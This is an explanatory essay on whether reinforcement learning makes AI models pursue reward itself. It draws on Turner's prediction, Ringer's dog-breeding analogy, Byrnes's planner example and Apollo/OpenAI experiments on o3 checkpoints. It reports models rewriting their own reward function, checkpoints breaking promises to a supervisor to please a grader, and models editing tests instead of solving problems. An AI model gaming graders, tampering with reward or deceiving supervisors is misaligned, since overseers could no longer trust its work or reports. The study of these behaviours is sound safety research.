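To separate these explanations, Turner suggests looking at whether a system chooses to get reward without doing the task or to do the task without getting reward. Suppose the robot trained with `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0` can either collect sugar while that line of code is switched off, or touch a wire that sets the reward signal to 1. A robot that wants sugar will collect the sugar. If the robot reliably goes for the wire, Turner calls it a "reward optimizer". The test requires the robot to know what the wire does, because otherwise it would ignore the wire even if it wanted reward.

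### Turner's prediction

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner made conceptual claims about what reward is and also predicted that deep reinforcement learning would not produce systems that mainly value reward for its own sake. He thought they might care about it a little, as many people seem to.

Turner's reason is that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, hence the name "cognition-updater". If you go out for pizza because it will be fun to see your friends, the good taste makes that thought more likely to guide you next time. If you had been thinking about activating your reward circuits, the taste would have strengthened that thought and made you a little more interested in reward, but it wouldn't have created the thought.

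A system that already wants something else may also have a reason to leave its reward signal alone. A robot that wants rubbish in bins might realise that pressing its reward button would make it keener on pressing the button, and then the rubbish would stay on the floor. This only protects a robot that can foresee the effect, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can.

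In a later essay, Turner defends the prediction but withdraws one argument for it, that a system early in training doesn't know about reward and so has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. This seems right for people, who become attached to their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward when its reinforcement learning begins. That text probably also includes claims that clever AIs always chase reward, and the model might apply this stereotype to itself. Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than they seemed in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one.

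Turner also set out what would prove this wrong. A published result would have to show a system choosing reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The system would have to learn this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving the grader. Finding an unintended way to complete the task would not count.

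*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) provided early evidence on reward tampering. A model rewrote its own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. Turner takes this rarity as support for the prediction. But a model can also pursue reward without tampering, by producing whatever the grader scores highly, and Turner accepts that there was no good experimental evidence about this.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues reward itself, either. If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating the way AIs talk in its training data, or seeking reward as a means to something else. The sentence shows that the model values reward for its own sake only if none of these explanations is right.

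### Does a trained model ever receive its reward?

Turner's prediction was about what systems mainly value. Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes the stronger claim that a model obviously won't learn the goal of getting more reward, because it never receives any. Ringer compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding from the ones that do. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command even though none of them has ever been given a biscuit.

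Ringer's main example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always on the right side of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Reaching the coin had always meant going right, just as reaching the box meant reaching something red in Turner's example.

CoinRun is good evidence that a system can learn to follow something that merely accompanied reward. It is weaker evidence that a system can't learn to follow reward itself, because the CoinRun agent had no way of knowing that a reward function existed. A language model can guess from a task that something will score its answer, even if it never sees the score. That knowledge might change how it behaves, just as Ringer's dogs might behave differently if they understood dog breeding.

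In response to Turner's essay, the writer Gwern and others objected that many learning algorithms do optimise reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay's claim to methods that adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The narrower claim still covers most reinforcement learning of language models.

The clearest exception is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. By definition, it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real systems will come to resemble it. MuZero, a game-playing program, is a more practical case. It learns to predict the rewards and values that moves will lead to, and searches for moves where these are high.

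However, a system can receive information about reward without pursuing it. A *decision transformer* learns from recordings of past behaviour, each labelled with the total reward it earned. A user then enters a target reward, and the system imitates the recorded behaviour that earned about that much. If the target is low, the system performs badly. It gets more information about reward than the language models Ringer has in mind, but it uses that information to select which behaviour to imitate and does not favour larger rewards.

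### A planner that consults its own estimates

Byrnes expects future brain-like AI to plan, so the limits of Turner's essay matter a great deal for such systems. In the design he has in mind, the system imagines plans, scores them with a learned value function, and carries out those that score well. When a reward arrives, the learning algorithm raises the value of whatever the system was thinking about at the time, which is often something in the world, such as sugar.

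Suppose the sugar robot works like this, and its value function gives 0.9 to the plan of fetching sugar. The robot then watches an engineer test the wire and correctly concludes that touching it would set the reward signal to 1. The robot has never touched the wire, so no reward has raised the value of doing so, and the plan of touching it scores 0. The robot wants what was rewarded rather than the reward signal, so it fetches the sugar even though it knows that touching the wire would bring more reward.

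This could change with experience. If the robot touches the wire by accident, the prediction error is +1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the wire's value rises from 0 to 0.1. After 22 touches, the wire's value passes 0.9, and the robot prefers it to the sugar. A robot that foresaw this might avoid the wire, much as people avoid heroin.

The robot could also have wanted the signal from the beginning. If it had been thinking "my reward is about to go up" whenever it found sugar, that thought would have acquired some of the value. Touching the wire would then score well the first time the robot considered it. And if the robot scored plans by the reward it predicted, rather than by a separate learned value for each plan, it would choose the wire as soon as it correctly predicted the reward from touching it.

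To determine whether a planner pursues reward, we need to know what it uses to compare plans as well as whether it predicts reward accurately. Byrnes's argument shows that a capable planner could fully understand its reward signal without pursuing it, but it doesn't show how likely this is in any particular system.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

A model that serves the grader acts exactly like one that serves the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about their graders to create conflicts between serving the grader and serving the developers.

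Changing a model's beliefs about what is rewarded can show whether it pursues reward itself. Suppose a program rewards a text for every letter e, and a model has learned to write texts full of e's. If we convince the model that the program now counts a's, a model that pursues e's for their own sake will keep writing them, while one that pursues reward will switch to a's.

Models may recognise a test if the prompt states the grader's preferences. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward this. So the researchers used a language model to write thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts, and trained the models on them instead. In one transcript, OpenAI's leaders insist on double quotation marks in code. The documents described what people and graders liked but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no examples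 of that behaviour to copy.

In early trials, the documents described only one party's preferences, and the method failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leaders would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader likes might conclude that users like it too.

The final design therefore uses two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader likes style X and users like style Y, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is:

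gap = rate of X when the grader likes X – rate of X when the grader likes Y

If the model uses X in 70% of programs in the first condition and 40% in the second, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 90% to 99%, for instance, is only 9 points but multiplies the odds by 11.

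To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the same leaning in the original model. That is plausible, but it means we should trust changes in the gap more than its exact size.

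### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. They came from an o3 training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers chose three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four parties, adding EU law as one that would probably matter little to a coding model. With six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies.

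Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, leaders or EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later checkpoints probably hadn't just become more responsive to everything they read. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but small or uncertain on others.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise.

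| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did afterward (87%). The 9% result is at least as interesting, because it comes close to Turner's choice between reward and the finished task. In that case the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, but the model usually left it unfinished, apparently because it believed the grader would reward honesty.

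The documents may also have made the models more honest by discussing honesty so much. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set than before. This effect could explain part of the fall to 9%, but it can't easily explain the 78-point gap, because both sets discussed honesty. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

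Training that rewarded cheating produced the largest gaps in favour of the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had trained two models on coding problems, and both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on one coding style. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more readily.

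This result links specification gaming to reward-seeking. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so they should not have affected the coding style of a model that had learned only to edit tests. The cheating models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. Turner is right that a model can game a task without seeking reward, but practice at gaming may make reward-seeking more likely.

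### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI research cited by Højmark and colleagues also found that reasoning about graders increased over the same o3 run. Anthropic looked inside its models for unwritten thoughts about graders and found signs of them in around 5% of the Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes it sampled. When researchers weakened the internal pattern that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that it had been using the pattern to score well.

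None of this meets Turner's conditions for a reward optimiser. In the promise test, the o3 checkpoints tried to earn what they thought the grader would give, but they didn't interfere with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that doesn't value reward in itself would still count if it pleased its grader to stop developers from changing it. Their definition is stricter in one respect, since Turner's reward optimiser needn't represent reward at all.

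The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The first published attempt to repeat them on another model did not find the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

This is a useful warning against assuming that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, but it isn't strong evidence that o3's result was a mistake, because the two models had different training. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to make their documents affect behaviour reliably, and they say that with a new model, it would be hard to tell whether reward-seeking was absent or the documents were poor.

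### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If some training produces reward-seekers and some doesn't, it would help to know what makes the difference. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how well its carriers do. A simple version for a trained model is:

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

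Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its answers, and those answers earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest earn 0.5. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the covariance between reward and thinking about the grader is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 – 0.5) = 0.027. The average reward is 0.53, so the share of answers with such thoughts rises by 0.027 / 0.53, or about 5 percentage points, to 15%. This can happen even if thoughts about the grader aren't part of the reward function.

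If the model never thinks about its grader, the covariance is 0 and the trait can't spread, however useful it would be. This is Turner's pizza argument in mathematical form, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same result in its simplest experiments. The retraction matters so much because pretraining on text about AI can raise the starting share from zero to a small amount, which reinforcement learning can then increase.

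Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way of measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments that people have so far mostly made in words. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several models and reinforcement learning methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

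Suppose, for example, that a model goes through 10,000 training episodes. It thinks about what the grader wants in 1% of them and otherwise relies on a habit specific to the kind of task at hand. The model then practices thinking about the grader in 100 episodes.

| Kinds of task | Practice for each specific habit | Practice for thinking about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 episodes | 100 episodes |
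| 100 | 99 episodes | 100 episodes |
| 1,000 | about 10 episodes | 100 episodes |

A model trained on one kind of task practices the habit specific to that task far more than it practices thinking about the grader. If training covers 1,000 kinds of task, the model gets little practice at each specific habit, but it can get better at thinking about the grader on every task. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. If the model initially thought about the grader in only 0.1% of episodes, reward-seeking and the specific habits would break even at about 1,000 kinds of task instead of 100. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, finds a similar trade-off.

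The table assumes that what the model learns about pleasing graders in one task carries over to the others. If a coding grader and an essay grader reward very different things, much of it may not. The table's reasoning also favours other strategies that work on every task, such as reading the instructions carefully or trying to be helpful. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural possibility because it is a simple goal that leads to high reward without unnecessary reasoning, but adds that some closely related goals have the same advantages.

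The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because the checkpoints differed in both the amount and the variety of their training. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, then use the contrasting documents to measure how much each copy favoured the grader.

### A learner that wants the signal

If future experiments proved that some model values reward for its own sake, we would know that the model has a goal, but we still wouldn't know whether its grader has one. The grader described in Højmark and colleagues' documents didn't exist. The researchers invented its preference about quotation marks, and the late o3 checkpoint changed its code to match. The change came from the checkpoint's belief about a grader and its tendency to act on such beliefs.

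A learner that wanted the reward signal might also not need the circuit that normally computes it. When the sugar robot touches the wire, the reward is 1 regardless of what `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0` computes.
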